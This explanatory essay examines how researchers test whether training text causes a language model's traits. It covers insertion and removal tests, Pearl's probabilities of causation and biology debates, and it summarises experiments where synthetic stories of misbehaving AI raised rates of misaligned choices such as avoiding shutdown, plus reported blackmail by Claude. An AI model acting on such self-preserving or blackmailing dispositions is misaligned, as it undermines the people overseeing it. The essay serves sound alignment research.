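# Sufficiency and necessity in tests of where a language model's dispositions come from

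## Four questions about the origin of a model's trait

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developers run an enormous body of text, the corpus, through a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model (its parameters). This procedure, rather than code written line by line, produces the model's skills and its habits, such as how readily it flatters, whether it admits ignorance, and what it does when an order conflicts with a rule. When a habit turns out to be harmful, people want to know which text caused it. Some researchers add documents to the training data and watch for the habit. Others take documents out, or start from a finished model and work backward to the examples that mattered. These methods answer different questions, and none of them directly identifies which text caused the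 habit in a particular model, although that is the question most people have in mind.

### How developers train a language model

Training runs in stages, and each stage starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in passages of text, and each error leads to a small adjustment of its parameters. This stage supplies most of the model's knowledge and its general command of language. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of six fully open models, reports that the largest was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and material in many languages.

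Midtraining continues pretraining's prediction task on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text, with more long documents, code, worked reasoning and examples of following instructions. The largest K2-Horizon model used about 1.9 trillion tokens for this stage. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and the later stages, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than the later stages. Leading models now include such a stage, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), but developers have published little about how they build it, so outsiders trying to trace a trait often cannot inspect the text.

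Up to this point the model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts it to conversation. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses and train the model to imitate them. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes this dataset as smaller than the pretraining corpus and of higher quality, and places SFT directly after pretraining. The order varies, but the K2 Team, for example, ran a last round of SFT at the end of training to repair gaps that showed up late.

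In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts rather than copying given responses. A scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grade may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Developers use this stage to bring a model's behaviour closer to what people want and, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes, to improve skills such as mathematics and using software tools. This stage makes a trait's origin harder to find, because much of the text that shapes the model is its own output. If a scoring rule accidentally rewards a bad habit, there may be no document to identify as the source. Researchers group SFT and reinforcement learning together as post-training.

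A trait in a finished assistant could have come from any one of these stages. It could also depend on two of them, for example if pretraining produces a habit and post-training never covers the situations where the habit appears.

To test what a given kind of text does to a model, researchers need documents that contain that content and little else. They usually have a language model write these synthetic documents. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure for teaching a model a false fact, for instance that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. The researchers start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then proposes types of document that might contain the claim (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), generates specific ideas for each type, writes the documents in full and revises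 them. The researchers mix 40,000 of these with as many ordinary web pages, partly to keep the model from bringing up cakes when someone asks about something else, and train on the mixture much as in pretraining. Synthetic documents can also tell stories in which an AI system behaves well or badly. It is a separate question whether thousands of documents written to make one point affect a model in the same way as that point does when it is scattered through the web.

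### Dispositions, rates and control runs

A disposition, or trait, is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) call much the same thing a "propensity" and distinguish it from capability. For example, a model may communicate very well and still have little tendency to manipulate anyone. A single bad answer does not establish a disposition, because models usually generate text partly at random and the same prompt can produce different answers. Researchers therefore run the model many times through an evaluation, which is a set of situations in which the trait could appear, and report the share of responses that show it.

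The situations can be as simple as multiple-choice questions. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used 4,174 short scenarios, each with one action that fits what the developers intend and one "misaligned" action that does not. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The measure of the disposition is the percentage of misaligned choices. Other evaluations let the model act in a staged setting. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, put models into simulated office jobs. In one job, the model had to filter spam, and the incoming emails included a security alert about AI. A second language model, given a written description of the bad behaviour, judged whether the first had wrongly marked the alert as spam.

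Such a rate depends on which situations the evaluation contains and in what proportions, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out, so the same model can look mild on one test and alarming on another. The rate may also reflect something other than the trait. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave models personality questionnaires and traced most of the differences between them to a tendency to favor one end of the answer scale, regardless of the item's content. They checked for this by pairing items such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious respondent agrees with the first and rejects the second, while a respondent with a habit of agreeing accepts both. Tice and colleagues take a related precaution by presenting the two actions in both orders. *The Evaluation Differential*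 (2026) discusses at length the concern that a model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, in which case the rate may not carry over to ordinary use.

These problems are less serious for tracing origins than they sound, because the relevant result is usually the difference between two models on the same test, and a flaw that affects both in the same way largely cancels out. Some flaws don't cancel out, because added text might change how a model handles the answer format without changing the trait.

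The second model in such a comparison comes from a control run, which matches the first run in everything except the text under study. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) contains an unusually clean example. The experimenters repeated the midtraining of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, from one saved starting point on three versions of the same 10-billion-token mix. The first version kept the original text and served as the control. The second replaced every "Okay" with "Chicken". The third started from the "Chicken" version and put "Okay," at the start of certain paragraphs that had begun with "Question:". All three runs used the same data order and the same random seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices. The edited words are therefore the obvious explanation for any difference between the resulting models.

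Few experiments get this close. Removing documents shortens the corpus unless others replace them, and the replacements may have effects of their own. Training runs are also expensive. In the experiments of Tice and colleagues, one run took about 20,000 hours of computing time on high-end chips, even though the model was far smaller than the leading ones. Many researchers therefore work with small models or repeat only a late stage of training.

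### Four questions, and the methods that go with them

Suppose a finished model has some trait, and its corpus contains a suspicious body of text. One can then ask:

1. Can text of this kind produce the trait?
2. Does the trait depend on this text?
3. Which text did produce the trait in this model?
4. Which examples would change this model's behaviour if they counted for more, or for less, in training?

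A house fire shows how much the answers to these questions can differ. A candle was burning under a curtain in the front room, and an old heater with bad wiring was running at the back. At midnight the candle set the curtain alight and the house burned down. Without the candle, the heater would have set the back room alight an hour later. A window was open the whole time, and the draught fed the flames.

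Suppose a candle sets fire to a curtain and the house burns down, but a heater would have destroyed the house later anyway. A test in another building could show that a candle can burn down a house. The loss of this house did not depend on the candle, because the heater would have destroyed it, but the candle is still what burned it down. Halpern and Pearl (2013), in *Causes and Explanations*, discuss a similar case in which two fires advance on a house and one arrives first. They observe that many juries would call that one the actual cause even if the other was certain to burn the house a little later. A slightly thinner candle would have lit the curtain just the same, whereas a window open a few centimetres less might have slowed the fire enough to save half the rooms. The window therefore had the most leverage over the damage, although it did not start the fire.

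Researchers use an insertion test to find out whether a kind of text can produce a trait. They train one model with added documents and a control without them, then compare how often each model shows the trait. If the rate is higher in the first model, the added text was enough to raise it, in that quantity and alongside everything else in that run. This is roughly what "sufficient" means for a training corpus. The result doesn't show what caused the trait in a model that somebody else trained on other data.

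A removal test checks whether a trait depends on particular training documents. Researchers remove the documents, train the model again, and see whether the trait disappears or weakens. If it does, the documents were necessary in that sense. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the documents may have played no part, or they may have contributed to the trait while another source was enough to produce it without them.

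No experiment directly tests which text actually produced the trait. Statisticians face the same difficulty in medicine and law. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) begins with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, had given them diabetes. The women had to show that the drug can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court was willing to consider the general claim for the highest dose, but it found the individual claims unproven in the two cases selected for closer attention. Data on many patients bear directly on the general claim. In an individual case, the woman is already known to have taken the drug and to have diabetes, and only the relation between the two is uncertain. Dawid and Musio argue that data can narrow this uncertainty but in general cannot remove it. *From Statistical Evidence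 to Evidence of Causality* (2013) quotes John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1843 that the effects of causes are far easier to study than the causes of effects.

A language model is easier to study than a patient in one respect, because a developer who has kept all the data and code can run the training again without the suspicious text. But this only answers the question about dependence again. If the night were rerun perfectly without the candle, the house would still burn, and that outcome alone would not show that the candle burnt it the first time. Similarly, *GUDA* (2026), a work on image generators, compares models trained with and without a group of images, and states that this comparison is not a causal claim about the individual case.

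The question about reweighting belongs to training data attribution. These methods start from a finished model and one of its behaviours, and score training examples by their estimated effect on that behaviour. An example's weight is how strongly it affects the parameters during training; doubling it is roughly like showing the example twice. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats full retraining without the examples in question as the ideal. Retraining for each document in a large corpus would take too much compute, so many practical methods estimate the effect of a very small change in weight instead. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a score is meaningful only once one has specified the behaviour, the change made to the example and the training process through which the change takes effect. They add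 that the effects of removing an example and reweighting it are generally different quantities, even when both are computed exactly. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also tests changes to an example's content. It selects 1,600 fine-tuning examples and, in separate runs, deletes them, doubles their weight, or rewrites the responses to favour or oppose the behaviour under study.

Dawid and Musio use "attribution" for the question of what caused the outcome in an individual case, but in machine learning it refers to methods that estimate the effect of changing the data. Readers who see that researchers "attributed" a behaviour to certain documents should check which meaning they intend.

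### Preventing, removing and explaining a trait

A developer who wants to keep a trait out of the next model benefits from knowing which kinds of text can produce it, and benefits more from knowing whether leaving one kind out would make any difference, given what else the corpus will contain. Filtering takes effort and may remove useful material, and if several kinds of text can each produce the trait, removing one of them has almost no effect. Knowing how the last model acquired the trait is of little use for this decision.

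Removing a trait from an existing model is a different task, and the trait's origin may not matter much for it. The usual remedy is more training, but *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) points out that this tends to suppress a behaviour while leaving the underlying capability, which a little further fine-tuning can recover. Filtering the data and retraining is more thorough, but the developer has to know what the trait depends on. If attribution scores are accurate enough, they might help identify the relevant examples when their wording doesn't reveal them.

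Someone explaining a trait, perhaps after an incident, needs to know what happened in that one model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) makes a claim of this kind when it says that Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, most likely picked up its expectations about AI from science fiction. The Next Web turned this into a headline, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). An experiment in which added stories changed some other model would support that claim only indirectly.

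## What sufficient and necessary mean for a training corpus

In logic, a condition is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome holds whenever the condition does, and necessary if the outcome never holds without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of Cockneys, traditionally defined as all and only the people born within the sound of the Bow Bells in London. Under that definition, being born in that area is both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney.

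No text in a training corpus is likely to be strictly sufficient or necessary for a disposition. Stories about deceitful machines would be sufficient only if every model trained on them deceived people, whatever else its corpus contained. They would be necessary only if no model could learn to deceive without them. Researchers who use these words about training data usually mean only that changing the corpus changed how often a model showed the behavior.

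### The trait rate and the two effects

Let D be a corpus, and let T(D) be the expected share of test responses that show the trait in a model trained on D. "Expected" means averaged over random seeds, because two runs on the same corpus can produce somewhat different models. If S is the text under suspicion, then

- insertion effect = T(D + S) − T(D)
- removal effect = T(D) − T(D − S + R)

where R is the replacement text that fills the space S leaves. In both cases a positive number means that the rate is higher with S than without it.

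If nothing replaces S, deleting S from D and adding S to D − S compare the same two corpora, so the two tests must give the same number. In practice, the results differ mostly because researchers start with different corpora. An insertion test usually adds documents to a corpus that already holds plenty of similar text, while a removal test takes the similar text away.

Replacement text complicates the removal effect, which one can split into two parts:

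T(D) − T(D − S + R) = [T(D) − T(D − S)] − [T(D − S + R) − T(D − S)]

The first bracket is the effect of deleting S and leaving the gap empty. The second is the effect of inserting R into the stripped corpus. Suppose deletion alone lowers the trait by 10 points and the replacement lowers it by another 5. The experimenter will record a removal effect of 15 points, a third of which is due to R. Tice and colleagues filled the gap in their filtered corpus by resampling the documents they had kept, which expanded roughly 454 billion tokens of distinct text to 500 billion. Repeating ordinary web pages probably has little effect on how a model behaves toward people, but the comparison includes any effect this has.

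T(D) is also hard to measure. Tice and colleagues' error bars show the spread over eight versions of the test prompt, which differ slightly in wording and in the order of the two answers. The error bars don't cover variation between seeds, which few people measure because each run is expensive.

### What the effects depend on

Both effects depend on the dose as well as the text, and the effect of a given dose depends on what the corpus already contains. Suppose the first thousand documents of some kind raise a trait from 10% to 40%, and the next thousand raise it only to 45%. If a developer's corpus already holds the first thousand, adding another thousand raises the trait by 5 points, while removing the existing thousand lowers it by 30. Someone who ran only the insertion test would conclude that such documents hardly matter.

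The choice of evaluation and training stage can change the answer just as much. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about misbehaving AI systems to an unfiltered web corpus, at about 1% of the tokens. On the 2,671 questions whose scenarios the documents covered, the rate of misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51%. On 1,503 questions from other sources, for which the team had written no documents, the rate was 40% with or without the addition. The team then gave the models trained with and without these documents the same post-training. On the covered questions, the model trained with them now had the lower rate. Tice and colleagues suggest that plentiful early examples of a bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. The insertion effect of these documents was therefore positive, zero or negative, depending on the questions and the training stage.

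"Sufficient" needs several qualifications here. The documents were sufficient to raise the rate of misaligned choices by six points on matched questions, at that dose, in that corpus, before post-training. They did not produce misaligned choices from nothing, since the model without them already made such choices almost half the time.

### Two sources in one corpus

The more serious trouble comes from other text that can produce the same trait. A small invented example shows how.

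Suppose a corpus contains two possible sources of a tendency to blackmail people. F is fiction in which an AI turns on its makers, and H is a collection of reports about human blackmailers. In 30% of test responses F is enough to bring about blackmail by itself, and in 20% H is enough. The two act independently, and nothing else in the corpus produces the trait. A response is then free of blackmail only when both sources fail, which happens in 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of cases, so

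T = 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44

Removing F lowers the rate to 0.20, a removal effect of 0.24. Removing H instead lowers it to 0.30, an effect of 0.14. These effects add up to 0.38, although removing both sources would lower the rate by the full 0.44. The difference of 0.06 is 0.3 × 0.2, the share of responses in which each source is sufficient on its own. Removing only one source doesn't change those responses, so they aren't included in either effect.

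Insertion errs in the other direction. Adding F alone to a corpus with neither source gives 0.30, and adding H alone gives 0.20. The sum, 0.50, is too high by the same 0.06 because it counts the overlapping responses twice, once from each test.

In this example, removing F lowers the rate by F's strength multiplied by the share of cases in which H fails, or 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the effect depends on how strong H is. If H were enough in 90% of responses, the rate would be 0.93 with F and 0.90 without it, and removing the same fiction would lower the rate by only 0.03.

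In more extreme cases, a test can miss a source completely. In the table's middle column, either source alone raises the rate to 0.44, and adding the other has no further effect. In the last column, the trait requires both sources, as it might if one body of text taught a model how blackmail works and another taught it to behave like an AI character with something to lose.

| | Independent sources | Either is enough | Both are needed |
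|---|---|---|---|
| Rate with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rate with F only | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Rate with H only | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Rate with both | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Effect of removing F | 0.24 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Effect of removing H | 0.14 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Shapley share of F | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Shapley share of H | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The middle column is overdetermination. Removing only F or only H from the corpus changes nothing, so an experimenter could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Insertion tests can mislead in the same way when the trait needs both sources. Adding only F or only H to a corpus with neither has no effect, but removing either one from the full corpus makes the trait vanish.

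Training a separate model on each of the four combinations would distinguish these cases. That is feasible for two sources, but ten kinds of text have 1,024 combinations. If each run used as much compute as Tice and colleagues' runs, the full set would take more than 20 million hours on high-end chips. Researchers therefore have to choose a few combinations, and they can miss the effect of a source they never vary.

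The last two rows divide the credit by a popular method from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for splitting a payoff among players who earned it together. One adds the sources in every possible order, records how much each raises the rate when it is added, and averages those increases for each source. In the independent case, F raises the rate by 0.30 if it comes first and 0.24 if it comes after H, an average of 0.27. H raises it by 0.20 if it comes first and 0.14 if it comes after F, an average of 0.17. These shares do sum to 0.44.

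That is useful if somebody needs a single number per source, such as to pay the owners of the text. It is a poor guide to what would happen if a developer changed the corpus. F and H each get 0.22 whether either one is enough or both are needed, but removing F does nothing in the first case and eliminates the trait in the second. The shares also depend on how one groups the documents. If either source is enough, and F consists of two folders that would each be enough alone, counting the folders separately cuts H's share from 0.22 to about 0.15, even though the corpus is the same.

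### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causal reasoning, introduced measures that put necessity and sufficiency on a scale from 0 to 1. They concern individual cases. For a language model, a case can be one test question put to the model that one random seed produces, with the randomness in the answer held fixed too. Let Y₁ record whether the trait would appear in that case if S were in the corpus, and Y₀ whether it would appear if S were not (1 for yes, 0 for no). X records whether S actually was in the corpus, and Y what actually happened. In this notation, the definitions that Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, set out are:

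- Probability of necessity: PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). Among cases that had the text and showed the trait, this is the share that would not have shown it without the text.
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). Among cases that had neither the text nor the trait, this is the share that would have shown the trait with the text.
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0). This is the share of all cases in which the trait would appear with the text and would not appear without it.

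An experiment usually cannot measure these directly. Every case belongs to one of four types: the trait appears either way (share a), only with the text (r), only without the text (l), or never (n). If p₁ is the trait rate with the text and p₀ is the rate without it, then p₁ = a + r and p₀ = a + l. PNS is r, PN is r/p₁, and PS is r/(1 − p₀), so all three depend on r, which p₁ and p₀ usually don't determine.

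The experiment measures p₁ and p₀ but not r. The difference p₁ − p₀ equals r − l, the share of cases in which the text produced the trait minus the share in which it prevented it. If p₁ is 0.44 and p₀ is 0.20, the text might have produced the trait in 24% of cases and prevented it in none, or produced it in 44% and prevented it in 20%. Since l cannot be negative, r is at least p₁ − p₀, and it cannot exceed either p₁ or 1 − p₀. The table below gives the resulting bounds. Its last two columns use the toy corpus with independent sources and take F as the text, so p₁ = 0.44 and p₀ = 0.20.

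| | Bounds from a randomised experiment | Value if the text never lowers the trait | Bounds for F | Value for F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNS | max(0, p₁ − p₀) to min(p₁, 1 − p₀) | p₁ − p₀ | 0.24 to 0.44 | 0.24 |
| PN | both limits above, divided by p₁ | (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ | 0.55 to 1 | 0.55 |
| PS | both limits above, divided by 1 − p₀ | (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀) | 0.30 to 0.55 | 0.30 |

Tian and Pearl proved that these bounds cannot be tightened without further assumptions or data. In the toy corpus, F never prevents blackmail, so the exact values apply. PS is 0.30, F's built-in strength, even though adding F to a corpus that contains H raises the rate by only 0.24. The formula divides this increase by the share of cases that lack the trait before F is added, which corrects for the cases where H already produces it. Tian and Pearl note that the formula matches what the psychologist Patricia Cheng called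 causal power, the effect of a cause when all other causes are absent.

PN gives different results for the same text. Of the responses that show blackmail, about 55% would not show it without F, and about 32% would not show it without H. The remaining 14% would still show it if either F or H alone were removed.

The table depends on two assumptions. The first is exogeneity, also known as no confounding, which means that whether a case had the text is unrelated to how it would have responded with or without it. This lets us interpret p₁ − p₀ as an effect of the text. Exogeneity holds if an experimenter decides at random which training runs receive S. Someone comparing finished models from different companies can't assume it, because a company that filters out violent fiction may also train its models more carefully in other ways.

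Tian and Pearl show how much this can matter with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised experiment, 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 die without it, which suggests that the drug caused about one in eight of the deaths among its users. Outside the experiment, half the patients choose the drug, and 2 of every 1,000 users die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users. Because non-users are half of all patients, their deaths amount to 14 per 1,000 patients overall, which is the number the experiment predicts if nobody takes the drug. So the patients who would have died anyway all chose not to take it, and the users who died must have died because of it, which makes their PN 1. Repeating this reasoning for a model's trait would require an experiment and many ordinary training runs with and without the text, and nobody has such a collection of runs.

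The other assumption is monotonicity, that the text never lowers the trait. This sets l to zero in the bookkeeping above, so the bounds shrink to a single value. Tian and Wu (2024), in *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation*, illustrate the assumption with smoking, which presumably never protects anyone from lung cancer. It is less obvious that monotonicity holds for text about AI. A story in which a machine's deceit ends in disaster might make a model more deceptive on one question and less deceptive on another, and the reversal after post-training in Tice and colleagues' experiment is a reason to be careful about assuming monotonicity.

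Tian and Wu also consider a different assumption, that the outcome with the cause and the outcome without it are independent after accounting for known differences between cases. In a randomised experiment with no such differences to account for, PN then equals 1 − p₀. For F that would be 0.80, compared with 0.55 under monotonicity. Both values are consistent with the same pair of rates, so a precise PN depends as much on the assumption as on the experiment.

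Without either assumption, a small average effect does not imply a small PN. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups, which could be two kinds of test question. In one group the outcome occurs in 40% of cases with the treatment and 10% without it. In the other, it occurs in 10% with the treatment and 80% without. Overall, the treatment lowers the rate from 45% to 25%, and the general bounds allow any PN from 0 to 1. Analysing the groups separately shows that at least 30 of the first group's 40 percentage points depend on the treatment. That is 15 of the overall 25 points, so PN is at least 0.6. A text could lower a trait on average and still be responsible for most of the bad responses that remain. Evaluations already sort their questions by topic, so researchers could do this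 calculation without extra preparation.

A developer can also train twice from the same seed, once with S and once without, and compare the two models' answers to each question. If only the model trained without S misbehaves on a question, that would be evidence against monotonicity. But the two runs are only loosely matched, because changing the corpus also changes which random choices apply to which documents.

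Courts have used a rough rule based on these quantities. If the rate with exposure is more than twice the rate without it, and nothing confounds the comparison, PN must be above one half, so the exposure was more likely than not necessary for the harm. Zhang and colleagues cite litigation over silicone breast implants in which a federal court in California required such a doubling. F passes, with 0.44 against 0.20, and H fails, with 0.44 against 0.30. Failing the test does not show that H was not necessary for a particular response. Tian and Pearl warn that PN and PS are too crude when a cause works through several intermediate steps. Theories of actual causation are used for such cases.

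### Causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient

Philosophers noticed long ago that most things people call causes are neither strictly necessary nor strictly sufficient for their effects. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) imagines experts who conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. They know the short-circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It was not sufficient either, since the house would not have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place.

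Mackie answers that the short-circuit belonged to a set of conditions that were sufficient together but would not have been sufficient without it. Other sets could also have been sufficient. He called such a cause an INUS condition, "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient". Formally, A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and some Y, "A and X, or else Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, but neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X stands for the conditions that must accompany A, and Y for all the other ways of getting P. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a similar scheme became the basis of the "sufficient cause model" of disease in epidemiology.

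F fits this description in the toy corpus. It leads to blackmail in only some responses, so it needs accompanying conditions, perhaps something about the question or the seed, and H provides another route to blackmail. We can know this without knowing what the accompanying conditions are. Mackie thought most causal knowledge was incomplete in this way. A positive insertion test is an example, because it shows that the text can complete a sufficient set in that training run but doesn't identify the rest of the set.

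Mackie also argued that a cause is always relative to a background, which he called the causal field. "What causes influenza?" may mean what separates people who catch it from people who don't, and then the virus is a good answer. But if the question is why only some people who carry the virus fall ill, the virus can't be the answer, because they all have it. In training experiments, the background corpus is part of the causal field. If a team fine-tunes one pretrained model on ten different datasets, all ten runs share the same pretraining text, so comparing them can't identify that text as a source of the trait, however much it contributed.

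For a statement about a single event, such as "the short-circuit caused this fire", Mackie usually also required that no other sufficient set was present on that occasion. This condition is not met when lightning strikes the straw in a barn just as a tramp drops a lit cigarette into it. Mackie thought people would hesitate to say that either one caused the fire, and that the ordinary concept of a cause does not settle such cases. The same problem arises for the 6% of toy responses in which F and H are each enough on their own.

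### The same words in biology

Biologists add and remove genes or neural activity much as machine learning researchers add and remove text, and they have disagreed about the same terms. In *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018) objected to using "necessary and sufficient", a term from formal logic, to lend authority to results that do not meet logic's standards. They mainly criticized its use in neuroscience, where researchers use light to switch chosen neurons on or off (optogenetics). They proposed "indispensable and inducing" as a replacement, but would prefer that scientists state the limits of each experiment.

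The Neurocritic's *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (2018) quotes an objection to the word "sufficient", which is that a manipulation may be enough to trigger an effect without being enough to carry it out. Switching on one group of neurons may start a fight between mice, but the fighting also requires the rest of the brain. The same distinction applies to documents added to a training corpus. A few thousand stories may be enough to trigger blackmail by a model, but the model learned about secrets, threats and email from other documents in the corpus, and part of its inclination to blackmail may have come from them too.

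Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, defended the old usage. They replied that geneticists call a gene necessary for a process if disabling it stops the process, and sufficient if boosting it makes the process happen to excess or where it normally would not. The words are shorthand for the results of these two experiments, and nobody who calls a gene sufficient believes it would act in isolation. On this reading, a gene can be sufficient without being necessary, because another gene does the same job, or necessary without being sufficient, because several genes have to work together. These two cases correspond to "either is enough" and "both are needed" in the toy corpus.

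Their defence of the wording seems right, at least among people who know the convention. A geneticist takes "sufficient" to mean sufficient in an organism with everything else in place, but a newspaper reader who hears that stories are sufficient to make an AI misbehave may well think the stories did it alone. Grace Lindsay goes further than either side in a 2025 essay in The Transmitter, *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*. She argues that complex behaviour depends on a large set of conditions that are sufficient only together, that neuroscientists almost never know the whole set, and that slightly different experiments can therefore support opposite conclusions about the same brain area. She would keep the experiments but use them to build models of how the system works. For language models, that would mean measuring how a text's effect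 depends on how much of it the corpus contains and what else is there, which is far more expensive than deciding whether the text is sufficient but also more informative.

Both camps agree that finding no effect after removing something proves little, because something else may compensate. Anderson and Sternberg cite studies in which briefly silencing a brain structure disrupted a behaviour that survived permanent damage to the same structure, presumably because the damaged animals had days or weeks to adapt. Similarly, a model trained from scratch without a text can learn the same habit from other sources throughout its training.

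When removing data stops a behaviour, the data may only have made the behaviour possible. Anderson and Sternberg call such causes permissive and distinguish them from instructive ones. Petrol is permissive, because a car needs it to move but goes no faster on a full tank than on a half-full one. The accelerator is instructive, because pressing it harder changes the speed. Removing either stops the car. Suppose that deleting every document about email made a model stop blackmailing people in a simulated office. The documents might have encouraged blackmail, or the model might no longer understand the situation well enough to attempt it. Adding more documents about email would help distinguish these explanations, because it should make little difference if the documents only helped the model understand the situation.

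In genetics, tests of sufficiency and necessity usually manipulate the same gene. Anderson and Sternberg concede that in neuroscience they often manipulate a population of neurons, and the neurons that produce a behaviour when switched on may not be the ones whose silencing prevents it. The problem is worse for training data, because the two tests rarely involve even the same population. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents written around particular test scenarios. In a separate run, they removed the 9.3% of their pretraining data that a keyword filter had flagged, which included general discussion of AI as well as passages about sinister machines. If the rate of a behaviour rises with the synthetic documents and falls without the flagged pages, something in the flagged pages was raising it, but not necessarily the pages that resemble the synthetic documents.

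## Experiments that add documents

Few teams have pretrained several models that differ mainly in one kind of text. Tice and colleagues did so with 6.9-billion-parameter models, which they pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on another 50 billion tokens. The midtraining mix was mostly long web pages and higher-quality text, but it also included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarize the models with the test's format.

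Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 test scenarios from published material on AI safety. Nearly two thirds came from articles, essays and podcast transcripts, and the rest came from a textbook. The misaligned action in each scenario would help a system pursue almost any goal, for instance by securing resources or avoiding shutdown.

For each question based on an article, other language models wrote thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation. On average, about 2,780 documents per question describe the AI taking the misaligned action, and about 2,815 describe it taking the aligned one and explain why it rejected the alternative. They include research papers, news stories, lecture transcripts, science fiction passages and film plots. The textbook questions have no such documents, so they test whether an effect carries over to new scenarios. We call the article questions matched and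 the textbook questions unmatched.

The team added the misaligned documents to one model's training data and the aligned documents to another's, with 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining. A baseline model trained on the ordinary text alone, and a fourth model trained on filtered text. The comparison with the baseline is close but not exact, because the team reused the baseline's pretraining from an earlier project and the other models received their data in a different order.

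The misaligned documents raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on matched questions, while the rate on unmatched questions stayed at 40%. The aligned documents instead lowered the rates to 9% on matched questions and 6% on unmatched ones.

The rise to 51% is hard to interpret on a two-choice test. A model that guessed at random would score 50%, as would one that always picked the first option, because every question appears in both orders. The misaligned documents may have given the model a slight preference for bad behaviour, or they may only have made it less decisive. A score of 9% is too far from 50% to be explained by guessing.

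### The same documents at different stages

Tice and colleagues also trained models that received the documents late. Some received them only in midtraining, and others received them in an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining, half of it synthetic documents and half repeated midtraining text. Both groups of models received about 500 million tokens of synthetic documents, roughly a tenth of the full amount. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices for each model, before and after identical post-training. The figures after post-training come from prompts that only explained how to answer.

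| Documents added | Stage | Matched, before | Unmatched, before | Matched, after | Unmatched, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 45 | 38 |
| Misaligned | Extra billion tokens | 74 | 68 | 46 | 39 |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 24 | 22 |
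| Aligned | Extra billion tokens | 1 | 1 | 15 | 13 |

Before post-training, a tenth of the misaligned documents, added at the very end, had almost five times the effect of the full set on matched questions. They also had a large effect on unmatched questions, where the full set had none. Guessing cannot explain rates of 67% or 74%, so these models are much better evidence that such documents can produce a preference for misaligned actions.

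The reversal after post-training also depended on when the models received the misaligned documents. It appeared in the model that had received them throughout (27%, against the baseline's 35%) but not in the models that had received them late (45% and 46%). Someone who ran only one of these versions could conclude that stories of misbehaving AI make the finished assistant worse or better, depending on the version.

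Part of this pattern may be an accident of one training run. The rate for the model given misaligned documents throughout fell sharply within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of those documents in its data stayed the same. Tice and colleagues call the drop unexpected and found no obvious fault in their setup. They trained only one model per condition, so they could not check whether the drop would happen again.

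### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

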